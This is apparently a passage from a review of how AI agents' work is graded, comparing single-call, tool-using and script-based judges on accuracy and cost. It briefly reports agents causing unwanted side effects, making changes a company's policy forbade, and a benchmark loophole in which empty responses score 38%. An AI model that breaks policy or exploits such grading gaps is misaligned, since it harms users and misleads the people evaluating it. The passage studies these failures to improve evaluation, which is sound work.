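Tools changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. GPT-5.5 got better at judging both successes and failures, accepting 71.8% of the hard successes instead of 56.4% and rejecting 90.0% of the failures instead of 80.7%. Gemini just became stricter. Qwen 3.6 27B went from accepting 93.8% of the successes to accepting 75.3%, while its rejection rate for failures rose only four percentage points. This is probably because Qwen didn't look at enough of the run. It opened about six screenshots per item, half as many as GPT-5.5, and a judge that hasn't opened the screenshot showing that a requirement was met can easily conclude that the requirement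 wasn't met.

### The harness and the missing screenshots

The same model's accuracy can vary widely between harnesses. On the hard items, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex and 70.4% in OpenCode, but only 51.2% in OpenHands, which is close to guessing. Testing Qwen only in OpenHands would have underestimated it. But the harness doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did better with tools and Qwen did worse. Even in its best harness, Qwen scored six points below its single call, while GPT-5.5 scored almost nine points above its single call in its worse harness.

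Judges were especially bad at identifying side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 78% of the runs that outright failed the main task, but only 24% of the runs with a harmful or unwanted side effect. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 12% of the runs with side effects, and most of the other judges were below 9%.

These numbers understate how often the judge rejects failed runs, because they count a rejection only if the judge also names the right category of mistake. Of the 301 hard failures, 107 were side effects, and GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301. It therefore rejected at least about 77 of the 107 side effects (72%), though often for a different reason. That is good enough for a pass-or-fail score, but less useful to someone who wants to know in which runs the agent sent a message to the wrong people.

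Lù and colleagues also removed parts of the input, using a separate set of 524 items. Balanced accuracy was 49.1% with the request and final screenshot but no action log, and 57.7% with the request and full action log but no screenshots. This fits the explanation for AJ-Bench's office tasks, where the single-call judges apparently also worked from action logs and had balanced accuracies between 53% and 69%. A judge that has the action log but no screenshots gains a lot from any tool that shows it the screen.

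### Whether the hard items were unfair to tool-using judges

The way the team chose the hard items could have biased the comparison against judges with tools. Three open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code) judged each item eight times, using tools, and an item counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. The hard items were therefore selected for the mistakes of tool-using judges. Other tool-using judges, particularly a closely related model such as Qwen 3.6 27B, may well make the same mistakes, while a single-call judge might make different ones.

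That doesn't fully explain the result, because judges should then have done better with tools on the easier items, which tool-using judges mostly got right. Six of the eight models were still better with a single call on those items, though often by very little. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 96.0% with a single call and 93.6% with tools. GPT-5.5 was still better with tools.

Recombining the two sets removes the selection. The paper reports separate accuracies for successes and failures only on the hard items, but that is enough to estimate the combined balanced accuracy to within about a point. With tools, it changes from about 77% to 87% for GPT-5.5, from about 83% to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from about 88.5% to 83.5% for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen's loss shrinks from seven points to five, so the selection probably exaggerated the loss but didn't create it.

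The team's robustness check can't detect this bias because all three models used to define the hard set were using tools. The check shows that the ranking of the judges barely changes when any one of those models defines the set, with correlations of 0.96 or higher.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The most important difference is that AJ-Bench's tools could produce new evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) lists failures that look correct in every frame, such as a spreadsheet formula typed but never saved, an image edit never exported, and a browser bookmark that doesn't persist. To catch these, a judge must be able to read the saved state. AgentHorizon's tools only offered another way to read a recording that the single-call judge had already received in full, though at lower resolution.

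Some of GPT-5.5's 12-point gain may come from sharper images rather than from searching. Small text in a spreadsheet or a recipient field may be unreadable at the lower resolution of 512 by 332 pixels, and the tool-using judge could open the original image. But Gemini and the Qwen models had their screenshots merged four to an image for the single call, and tools didn't help them. Lù and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes the whole harness at once, so it can't separate these effects.

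Experiments that change fewer things at once give better evidence on access. Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on recordings and on live machines, against a single-call judge using the same model. On recordings, VeriCUA's balanced accuracy was 3 to 8 points higher than the single call's. On live machines, its lead was 13 points on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), 10 on scientific software (ScienceBoard) and 5 on desktop tasks (OSWorld). Live access seems to help more on phones, where the lead on recordings was under 5 points, but on OSWorld the lead was larger on recordings. The two sets of numbers are only loosely comparable, because the recorded and live runs were different and the live version could decline to decide. It did so in 18% to 30% of cases, which were counted as rejections.

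A narrower test in the same study is more convincing. On live phones, the team first let VeriCUA inspect only the screen, then also let it read files and application data. With the added access, it reached a verdict more often and recognised more successes, without producing more false positives. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an application's stored data.

*Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of letting the judge inspect the environment. Its system is called VeriCUA but is unrelated to the other system of that name. A small trained judge decides what to check, and a second model carries out the checks on the live desktop. On 414 OSWorld runs, the same trained judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts 74.1% of the time when it couldn't request any checks and 82.0% when it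 could request up to two rounds. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the judge can answer "uncertain", and when it can't request checks to resolve the uncertainty, that answer presumably counts as wrong.

### Knowing what to check

Live access does little to help a judge that uses it badly, and a larger model doesn't necessarily use it better. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave three off-the-shelf models the same prompts and the same live access on desktop, phone and web tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% agreement, while Kimi K2.6 and the far smaller Qwen3-VL-4B both averaged 69.6%. GPT-5.4 was much the best of the three on desktop tasks (81.9%) but the worst on phone tasks (64.0%). After being trained to choose which checks to request and when to stop, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 74.1%.

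In the paper's examples, training changed what the judge asked the checking model to do. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 asked for a complete slide-by-slide comparison, and the checking model kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained judge asked it to find one slide without notes, since one such slide was enough to fail the run. In another example, the judge had to establish whether the agent had turned off the Presenter Console setting. When the request named only the setting, the checking model searched for nine steps without success. The trained judge also told it to look in the options under the Tools menu, and the check took two steps.

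The trained judge also depended very little on the skill of the model doing the clicking. Replacing that model with versions with 35, 9 or 4 billion parameters changed agreement by less than a point.

Skill probably explains part of the AgentHorizon results too. The benchmark's general-purpose harnesses give the judge the file locations and leave the search strategy to the model. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA guides the search much more closely. It looks through the recording, writes a list of requirements, then searches forwards for support and backwards for contradictions, and it doesn't accept the agent's own statements as proof. Using recordings alone, it was more accurate than a single call. The extra computing doesn't seem to be the reason, because on the OSReward recordings VeriCUA with a reduced budget had 86.4% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for ten repeated single calls.

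### When there is nothing to inspect

The November 2026 survey by You and colleagues might look like further evidence against tools. It compares judges on three benchmarks in which a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so guessing scores about 50%. The survey's overall accuracies are:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agentic** | | | |
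| TIR-Judge | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| **Not agentic** | | | |
| Think-RM | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RRM | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

The survey fairly concludes that agentic judges are not always more accurate than non-agentic ones. TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, is the only agentic judge that beats all three of the others on RM-Bench, but it scores slightly below two of them on JudgeBench.

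But the table provides very little evidence about judging agents' work. The judges run on different models. The three that aren't agentic were trained to reason about which answer is better, while VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification ran on an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B. The survey's definition of "agentic" is also broad enough to include Multi-Agent Verification, which adds up approvals from several checks of different aspects of an answer.

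The benchmarks give a judge few reasons to look for evidence. Running code can help with a programming question, and a search can settle a disputed fact, but a pair of finished answers comes with no saved workbook, sent message or member list to inspect. You et al. say that comparisons on fixed pairs only partly capture how a judge actively seeks evidence, and they call for dedicated benchmarks to establish when doing so makes verdicts more reliable.

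## What does each kind of judge cost?

Model providers charge one price for each token a model reads as input and a higher price for each token it writes as output. Judges usually read far more than they write, so the number of input tokens gives a first estimate of the cost.

### How many tokens each design reads

Let $L$ be the length of the transcript in tokens and $K$ the number of criteria in the rubric. A judge that covers the whole rubric in a single call reads the transcript once, or $L$ tokens. A judge that makes a separate call for each criterion reads it $K$ times, or $K \times L$ tokens.

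A staged judge usually falls between the two. Suppose it rates $N$ screenshots one at a time, with $p$ tokens of instructions in each call, and then sends $E$ tokens of selected evidence to a final call. It reads $L + Np + E$ tokens in total.

For an agentic judge, the cost depends mostly on how many turns it takes. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation again at every turn. If the judge starts with $c$ tokens and each turn adds $d$ more, the total over $T$ turns is

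$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c + (t-1)d\big] = Tc + d\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

With $c = 10{,}000$, $d = 2{,}000$ and $T = 20$, this comes to 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens, although the conversation never exceeds 48,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so the total for a 40-turn session is 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many.

### How caching changes the bill

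With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's computation for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

An agentic judge benefits a great deal, because each turn repeats the previous prompt and adds something at the end. If cached tokens cost a fraction $\beta$ of the full price, and everything repeated comes from the cache, the session costs as much as

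$$(1-\beta)\big[c + (T-1)d\big] + \beta\left[Tc + d\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\right]$$

full-price tokens. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, that is 101,200 tokens instead of 580,000.

The table compares the designs at these prices for a transcript of 100,000 tokens and a rubric of 25 criteria. The staged judge rates 50 screenshots, using 2,000 tokens of instructions for each, and forwards 20,000 tokens of evidence.

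| Design | Input tokens | Input cost, no caching | Input cost, ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, whole rubric | 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| One call per criterion | 2,500,000 | $12.50 | $1.70 |
| Staged judge | 220,000 | $1.10 | $0.66 |
| Agentic judge, 20 turns | 580,000 | $2.90 | $0.51 |

With ideal caching, the agentic judge's input costs about the same as one reading of the transcript. Its output costs more because it writes at every turn, which adds $0.18 at 300 tokens per turn.

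The savings from caching depend on how the developer arranges the prompt. When a judge makes one call per criterion, the transcript has to come before the criterion, because otherwise the prompts differ almost from the start and there is little to reuse. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured caching in over 500 sessions of web-research agents, which run in the same kind of loop as an agentic judge. The best caching setup for each model cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A timestamp near the start of the prompt, or a list of tools that changes between calls, can cancel the discount. Stored prompts also expire after anywhere from five minutes to 24 hours.

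Published costs differ in whether they include cache discounts. *OSWorld-Pro* leaves the discounts out of its judge's cost but applies them to the cost of the agents' runs, so dividing the judge's cost by the agents' would make judging look too expensive.

### What the judges in AgentHorizon used

Lù and colleagues recorded the resources that each tool-using judge needed per run in AgentHorizon. These are averages for seven of the ten judges:

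| Model | Input tokens | Tool calls | Images opened | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 513,556 | 18.6 | 11.9 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,393,271 | 24.2 | 30.2 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 554,387 | 9.2 | 7.8 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 323,808 | 20.0 | 8.4 | $0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 452,266 | 10.6 | 8.3 | $0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1,041,455 | 8.1 | 3.6 | $0.09 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (self-hosted) | 243,440 | 8.1 | 6.0 | $0 |

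GPT-5.5's figures are close to the worked example of 20 turns and 580,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, its input would have cost $2.57 without caching. The total was $0.40, so if Lù and colleagues paid the prices listed in TraceBench, at least 94% of the input came from the cache.

The number of tool calls doesn't reliably predict the number of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 27B both made 8.1 calls per run, but Gemini read over four times as many tokens. Token use also depends on how much each call returns, since one request for a long file can add more to the conversation than ten small ones.

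Qwen's cost is listed as zero only because there was no provider to pay. *Think Before You Act* (2026) estimates the cost of self-hosted judges by timing them on a rented graphics processor at an assumed $2 per hour. A request to Qwen3.8-27B took 4.02 seconds of processor time, which costs about a fifth of a cent if the processor is never idle.

The AgentHorizon paper gives no matching prices for its single-call judges, so we can't use it to calculate how much more the tools cost. We can set a rough bound for GPT-5.5. At $5 per million input tokens, $0.40 buys 80,000 tokens, or about 660 for each step of a median run (121 steps). The single-call judge received one small screenshot and one action per step, which probably takes fewer tokens, so the single call was probably cheaper. With GPT-5.5, it was also much less accurate.

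### Four graders on bankers' work

BankerVerifierBench (Dücker et al., November 2026) measures both the cost and the accuracy of judges. It has 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a merger model, drawn at random from a larger benchmark. Tasks in that benchmark take a banker five hours on average. Each of the 24 tasks has one agent run and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria. Two practising bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements.

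About a third of the criteria were unmet. The main measure is F1 on the unmet criteria, so a grader scores well by finding faults without raising false alarms. A grader that marked every criterion unmet would score 0.504.

The team compared four graders:

- Gandalf, their own environment-inspecting judge, graded each rubric in two sessions of about 50 criteria.
- Archipelago compares the files before and after the run, converts the changed documents to text, and makes one call per criterion.
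- Agent-as-a-Judge, the 2024 design by Zhuge and colleagues, follows fixed steps to find and read files.
- AutoRubric sends the full transcript with every criterion and can't open the finished files.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the model for all four, the results were:

| Grader | F1 on unmet criteria | Criteria judged wrongly | Cost for all 24 tasks | Relative to the cost of the agents' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
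| Gandalf | 0.864 | 9.2% | $9.81 | 0.7× |
| Archipelago | 0.852 | 10.3% | $46.73 | 3.3× |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.702 | 18.5% | $53.25 | 3.7× |
| AutoRubric | 0.80–0.85 | 11.1% | $80.92 | 5.6× |

(The range for AutoRubric follows from its error rate and from Archipelago's position as the strongest of the other three.)

The difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago is small enough to be due to chance, so Gandalf achieved similar accuracy at about one-fifth of the cost. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf was both cheaper and clearly more accurate, scoring 0.892 for $49.46 against Archipelago's 0.765 for $144.64.

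Three of the four graders cost more than the agent runs they graded. The 24 runs cost $14.36, or $0.60 each. Grading each run with AutoRubric cost $3.37.

Handshake AI built both Gandalf and the benchmark, and only Gandalf received the team's written guidance on banking conventions. The guidance probably doesn't explain the result, since F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in the ablation of guidance and MCP tools. When guidance was provided, the tools added $2.94 to a cost of about $22 with no measurable gain.

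A comparison with RewardKit also suggests that the savings aren't specific to Gandalf. RewardKit is a separately developed judge that also opens the files and chooses its own checks. It matched Gandalf's F1 on three of four models, fell 0.012 behind on the fourth, and cost 24% to 44% less on all four. With GPT-5.4 mini, most of the saving came from output tokens, since RewardKit made about 31 model requests per task compared with Gandalf's 43.

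### Why opening the files can be cheaper

AutoRubric was expensive because it read each transcript once per rubric criterion, or about a hundred times. Dücker and colleagues gave up on it with GPT-5.4 after a single task cost $189. Each request used about 357,000 input tokens, so a rubric of median length, 104 criteria, takes about 37 million. The agents used 35.6 million input tokens to produce all 24 pieces of work.

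An inspecting judge can open a workbook once and then check dozens of criteria against it. Gandalf made 43 requests per task with GPT-5.4 mini, or about 22 in each of two sessions. With the illustrative values of $c$ and $d$ used earlier, the judge would read about 1.4 million tokens over those two sessions. The actual difference in cost was smaller than these token counts imply, about eightfold with Gemini 3 Flash.

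But Gandalf's cost is low partly because it covers many criteria in one session, not only because it opens the files. BankerVerifierBench didn't test a single call with the transcript and all 104 criteria, which would read only about 357,000 tokens. It shows that inspecting the files can cost less than rereading a long transcript for every criterion, but not whether it costs less than reading the transcript once.

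The number of criteria per session has a large effect on Gandalf's own cost:

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost for all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| About 51 | 0.862 | $10.16 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Grading 16 criteria per session instead of 64 raises F1 by about two points but costs two and a half times as much. With fewer than 16 per session, the extra sessions add cost without improving the verdicts.

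Rereading the work for each criterion adds less to the cost when the work is short. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded essays, chat replies and similar texts, judging the criteria either all together or one at a time. Judging them one at a time raised the cost, but by far less than in proportion to the number of criteria.

Gandalf's cost also varied about eightfold with the choice of model, from $6.16 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (F1 of 0.719) to $49.46 with GPT-5.4 (0.892). GPT-5.4 mini came close to the top score, with 0.883 for $14.00. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.895 but, despite its low price per token, cost $48.62, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it made about one and a half times as many calls and each call contained more text.

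Judges with similar F1 scores can also make different kinds of errors. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly accepted 92 fewer criteria per pass than Gemini 3 Flash and wrongly rejected 155 more. Its F1 was only slightly lower (0.849), so a developer who compared only F1 and cost would miss this difference.

### Where reading the transcript was nearly as good

The same team ran the four graders on a second dataset, called OpenClaw, with 24 personal-assistant tasks such as managing a calendar or messaging contacts. It has 396 criteria, of which 59.6% were unmet, so marking everything unmet would score 0.747. With Gemini 3 Flash, the results were:

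| Grader | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost for all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.955 | $7.68 |
| AutoRubric | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | 0.842 | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | $12.12 |

Here AutoRubric came close to Gandalf for less than a fifth of the cost. The rubrics have about 16 criteria per task instead of about 100. AutoRubric's cost per criterion also fell from 3.3 cents to 0.4 cents, which suggests that the transcripts were much shorter. They probably also held more of the evidence, because sending a message or creating an event leaves a tool call in the record.

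Per pass, Gandalf judged about nine more of the 396 criteria correctly and cost $6.25 more, or roughly 70 cents for each extra correct verdict. The extra cost could be well worth it for a benchmark that people will cite, but less so for a nightly test. The dataset is internal to Handshake AI, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

### A rival team's comparison

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested the same graders against Sauron, a judge they built at Scale AI. Sauron queries both the transcript and the final state in small pieces, and checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict. The test covered 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 human-labelled criteria, and every judge ran on GPT-5.6 Sol:

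| Judge | Evidence beyond the agent's final reply | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and transcript | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | State | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and transcript | 0.52 | $235 |
| AutoRubric | None | 0.65 | $76 |

Each team found that its own judge won, and the results also depend on the settings. AutoRubric had only the final reply here, so its score doesn't measure how well it grades from transcripts. Gandalf ran with a target of 16 criteria per session, which costs more than the larger sessions its developers used in their own comparison. Runs averaged 26 criteria, so using one larger session per run might have removed much of Sauron's 23% cost advantage. Still, two competing teams found Archipelago several times as expensive as Gandalf.

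Sauron's ablations, on a smaller set of 860 criteria, are consistent with the token arithmetic. Putting the full transcript in the judge's context tripled the cost and raised F1 by only 0.01. Giving each criterion its own session raised the cost by 63% and slightly lowered F1. Removing the check on each claim cut the cost by 40% but lowered F1 by 0.03.

Small queries save less when the judge has to rule something out, because confirming that a trace contains no error of a given type can require reading all of it. On TRAIL, where the task is to find every error in a trace, Sauron was more accurate than the benchmark's own single-call judge on every measure, but it cost $841 compared with $405.

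### Costs that the token bill leaves out

The prices for BankerVerifierBench exclude the computers that run the sandboxes, the service that converts documents for Archipelago, and failed attempts. None of the papers reports the cost of preserving or rebuilding the environment that a judge inspects. That cost is close to nothing for a workbook in a folder, but for a virtual machine with several applications it could easily exceed the cost of the model calls.

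Other models used in an evaluation can add to its cost. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a model simulates the shopper. Per trial, the judge used about 90,000 tokens and the simulated shopper about 257,000, which together cost $0.59.

Inspection also takes longer. In *MCAIR* (2026), a single call took about 1 to 3 seconds on full transcripts of only about 5,000 tokens. Sanayei and colleagues graded ten assistant runs one after another in 17 minutes with Sauron and 71 minutes with Gandalf. Running several sessions in parallel helps when there are thousands of runs to grade, but not when an agent is waiting for one verdict before it continues. A check coded as a script takes microseconds (*Not Self-Decidable*, 2026).

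Engineering effort is harder to estimate. Rosset and colleagues' staged judge took about 5,000 lines of code and prompts, and Sanayei and colleagues had to write an adapter for each existing grader to fit it to their data. A single-call judge needs only a prompt and a way to shorten the transcript, which a developer can write in an afternoon.

For a small evaluation, human labels may cost more than everything else. In AgentHorizon, each recording took four hours to make and another 3.15 hours to review. Ordinary checking should be faster, because that review included repeated passes to build a benchmark. But even at half an hour per run, labelling 100 runs would take 50 hours, while GPT-5.5 could judge them for about $40.

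### Starting cheap and escalating

A developer can also send every case to a cheap judge first and pass on only the uncertain ones to a costly judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) developed an early version, in which the cheap judge's confidence decides whether its verdict stands and the method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. If a share $e$ of the cases goes to the costly judge, the average cost per case is

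$$C = C_{\text{cheap}} + e \times C_{\text{costly}}.$$

If a $0.05 single call grades every case and 30% of cases are then escalated to a $0.40 inspecting judge, the average cost is $0.17 per case. Escalation costs more than using the inspecting judge for every case when the escalated share, $e$, exceeds $1 - C_{\text{cheap}}/C_{\text{costly}}$, which is 87.5% at these prices.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and probabilities but writes no text. Jev costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. Jev had to choose the better of two responses. They accepted its verdict if its confidence was at least 0.9, a threshold they had set in advance using other examples.

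On 1,610 pairs, the two-step judge escalated 31% of cases. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The formula predicts about 32%. The actual cost was higher because the set combines two benchmarks, and the harder one had both more escalations and more expensive cases. Within each benchmark, the formula is accurate to about a point:

| Benchmark | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone | Change in accuracy |
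|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 25% | 27% | +1.3 points |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 65% | 67% | −0.7 points |

The savings shrink when the cheap judge is weak. In a live test on two new sets of difficult questions, the two-step judge matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of cases and saved only a quarter of the cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a first judge that performed near chance, so at least 92% of cases escalated and there were almost no savings.

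The threshold also has to suit the task. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the costly judge, their rule gave a threshold of 0.7, which was fine on RewardBench but reduced accuracy by 4.8 points on JudgeBench. They recommend choosing the threshold using about 100 labelled cases of the same kind, and accepting it only if a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy is small.

Escalation mainly saves money, because cheap and costly judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev was most confident and wrong, three inexpensive language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Escalating from Jev to those models or their more expensive versions never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the best possible thresholds.

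These experiments used response pairs and short texts. In long agent runs, a judge can also be confident because it hasn't seen the contrary evidence. In the workbook task, a single-call judge would be confident about the recipients, so the case would never reach the judge that could look up the group's members.

A safer rule is to decide when to escalate based on the type of criterion. Sauron's instructions roughly follow this rule: the judge uses the agent's reply alone to grade criteria about its wording, but must inspect the state or the transcript to grade anything about what the agent did or what now exists. For the workbook, a single call could check whether the agent's closing report mentions the third-quarter figures, while the inspecting judge would always check the formulas and the recipients.

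## When is a script that checks the final state better than a model?

A script could also do the two workbook checks that call for an inspecting judge. It can open the saved file to see whether the total is a formula, and it can check the recipients by comparing the Finance group's members with the staff directory. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. A judge that can look up the same facts may still get them wrong, as DeepSeek-V3.2 often did on AJ-Bench's database tasks.

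### Small mistakes on a desktop

The benchmark in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts to check the final state of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Agents wrote the scripts, which read each application's state through its most reliable channel, such as a browser's debugging interface or a settings database. The average task has 6.9 checks.

People labelled 120 completed runs, and the team compared their labels with the verdicts of the scripts and of a staged judge that used the same checklist. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to hold evidence, and examined their screenshots. It could also request more. The scripts matched the human labels on 113 runs, and the judge matched them on 95.

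Wei and colleagues attribute the gap partly to near misses. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or format the wrong selection, and the result looks about right in a screenshot. A script that reads the cell finds both values in it. The gap was larger for work in a terminal, where the window shows only part of the output. The judge had to guess the rest, while a script could check what the commands had changed.

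Both explanations concern access, because the scripts read the application's state and the judge saw pictures of it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a script does better than a judge that can open the same spreadsheet. The tasks also suited scripts, because the team filtered them for outcomes that a script could inspect. The team still had to leave out 17 tasks that scripts couldn't fully check. In a diagram, for example, a script may not be able to tell whether an arrow visibly connects two boxes.

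Most of the scripts' lead over a model judge came from fixing bugs that a model had helped to find. Before the fixes, the scripts agreed with people on 85.2% of the same 120 runs, or about 102, only seven more than the judge. To find the bugs, the team ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a model evaluate each run separately. The model and the script disagreed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. The repair process fixed 68 of those 76.

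The harness can also cause a script to pass a run that should fail. When an agent stops, the OpenComputer harness tries to save the open file in applications where saving matters. If an agent had emailed the budget workbook without saving its changes, this step would save the right figures to disk, and a script that read only that file would pass the run. To catch the mistake, the script would also have to open the attachment.

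### A rule that needs only two facts

A much simpler check can also be useful. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 runs by two OpenAI models from 2025 on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. Im compared the benchmark's own script with a judge that read the transcript and with a rule that makes no model call. The rule fails a run if the task called for a change to the database and the agent made none, or if the task called for no change and the agent made one.

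The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, repeated its verdict on 98.2% of the runs but agreed with the benchmark's script on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the script failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict, and their labels matched the script's verdicts far more often than the judge's.

In 11 of those 120 runs, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. The judge passed all 11. It still passed 11 when it had the policy document, and 10 when it had the full transcript instead of a shortened one. These are the results for several graders, with full transcripts for all the judges:

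| Grader | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 77% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's script | 82% | 0 | 40 | 9 |

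The rule scored perfectly on the 11 runs largely because of how Im defined them. A run counted as a forbidden change if the annotators thought the decision was wrong and the agent had made a change where the benchmark expected none. The rule flags every run that meets the second condition, so it couldn't have missed any of the 11.

The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten more than the rule but also failed more good runs. When it had the policy document, it caught nearly all the wrong decisions but rejected 40 of the 55 entirely correct runs.

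Eleven cases are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they were independent, passing 11 of 11 would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate above about 72%, and passing 6 of 11 with a rate between 23% and 83%. The real uncertainty is greater because Im ran each task 24 times, so some of the 11 cases may repeat the same mistake. Im also chose the 120 runs partly based on how the graders had disagreed. These results are enough to conclude that GPT-4.1 mini is poor at catching forbidden changes on these tasks. They provide little evidence about how often GPT-5.6 Sol would miss one, and none about the newest models.

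The rule also doesn't have to do the hardest part of the task, deciding whether the policy allows each change, because that was already decided when the benchmark was built. Im suggests that a company could specify, for each type of request, whether a change should occur. But the type of request isn't enough, because some cancellation requests qualify and others don't. Someone would have to turn the fare conditions into code, which would make the rule much less simple.

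### Scripts that reject good work

Scripts often fail runs that a person would pass. Cui and colleagues, who tested their interface-probing judge on OSWorld-Verified, also audited that benchmark's scripts. They reviewed every run the scripts had accepted and found no false acceptances. Two annotators agreed that the scripts had wrongly failed 34 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had found 37 such runs and the other 35.

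According to the scripts, the agent succeeded on 55.9% of the 361 tasks. Adding the 34 agreed cases raises this to about 65%, which means the scripts rejected roughly one successful run in seven. One script failed an agent for switching Chrome to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings menu. Another task asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent used column D, and the script looked only in C. (A person might reasonably have complained about the gap, too.)

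Tests for code have the same problem. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) can be too strict because they were written to validate that specific change. Careful screening helps, but it takes a lot of work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for various reasons and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

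### Scripts that accept bad work

The audit of OSWorld-Verified examined agents that were trying to do the tasks, on a benchmark that its developers had already revised. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in ten popular benchmarks and found that in seven of them, a passing grade didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task.

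The simplest example comes from tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Im used. An agent that returns empty responses scores 38% on its airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for those the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Im's rule has the same weakness, because when a task expects no change, it counts any run that makes no change as a correct refusal. A judge that read the transcript could at least detect that the customer never got an answer.

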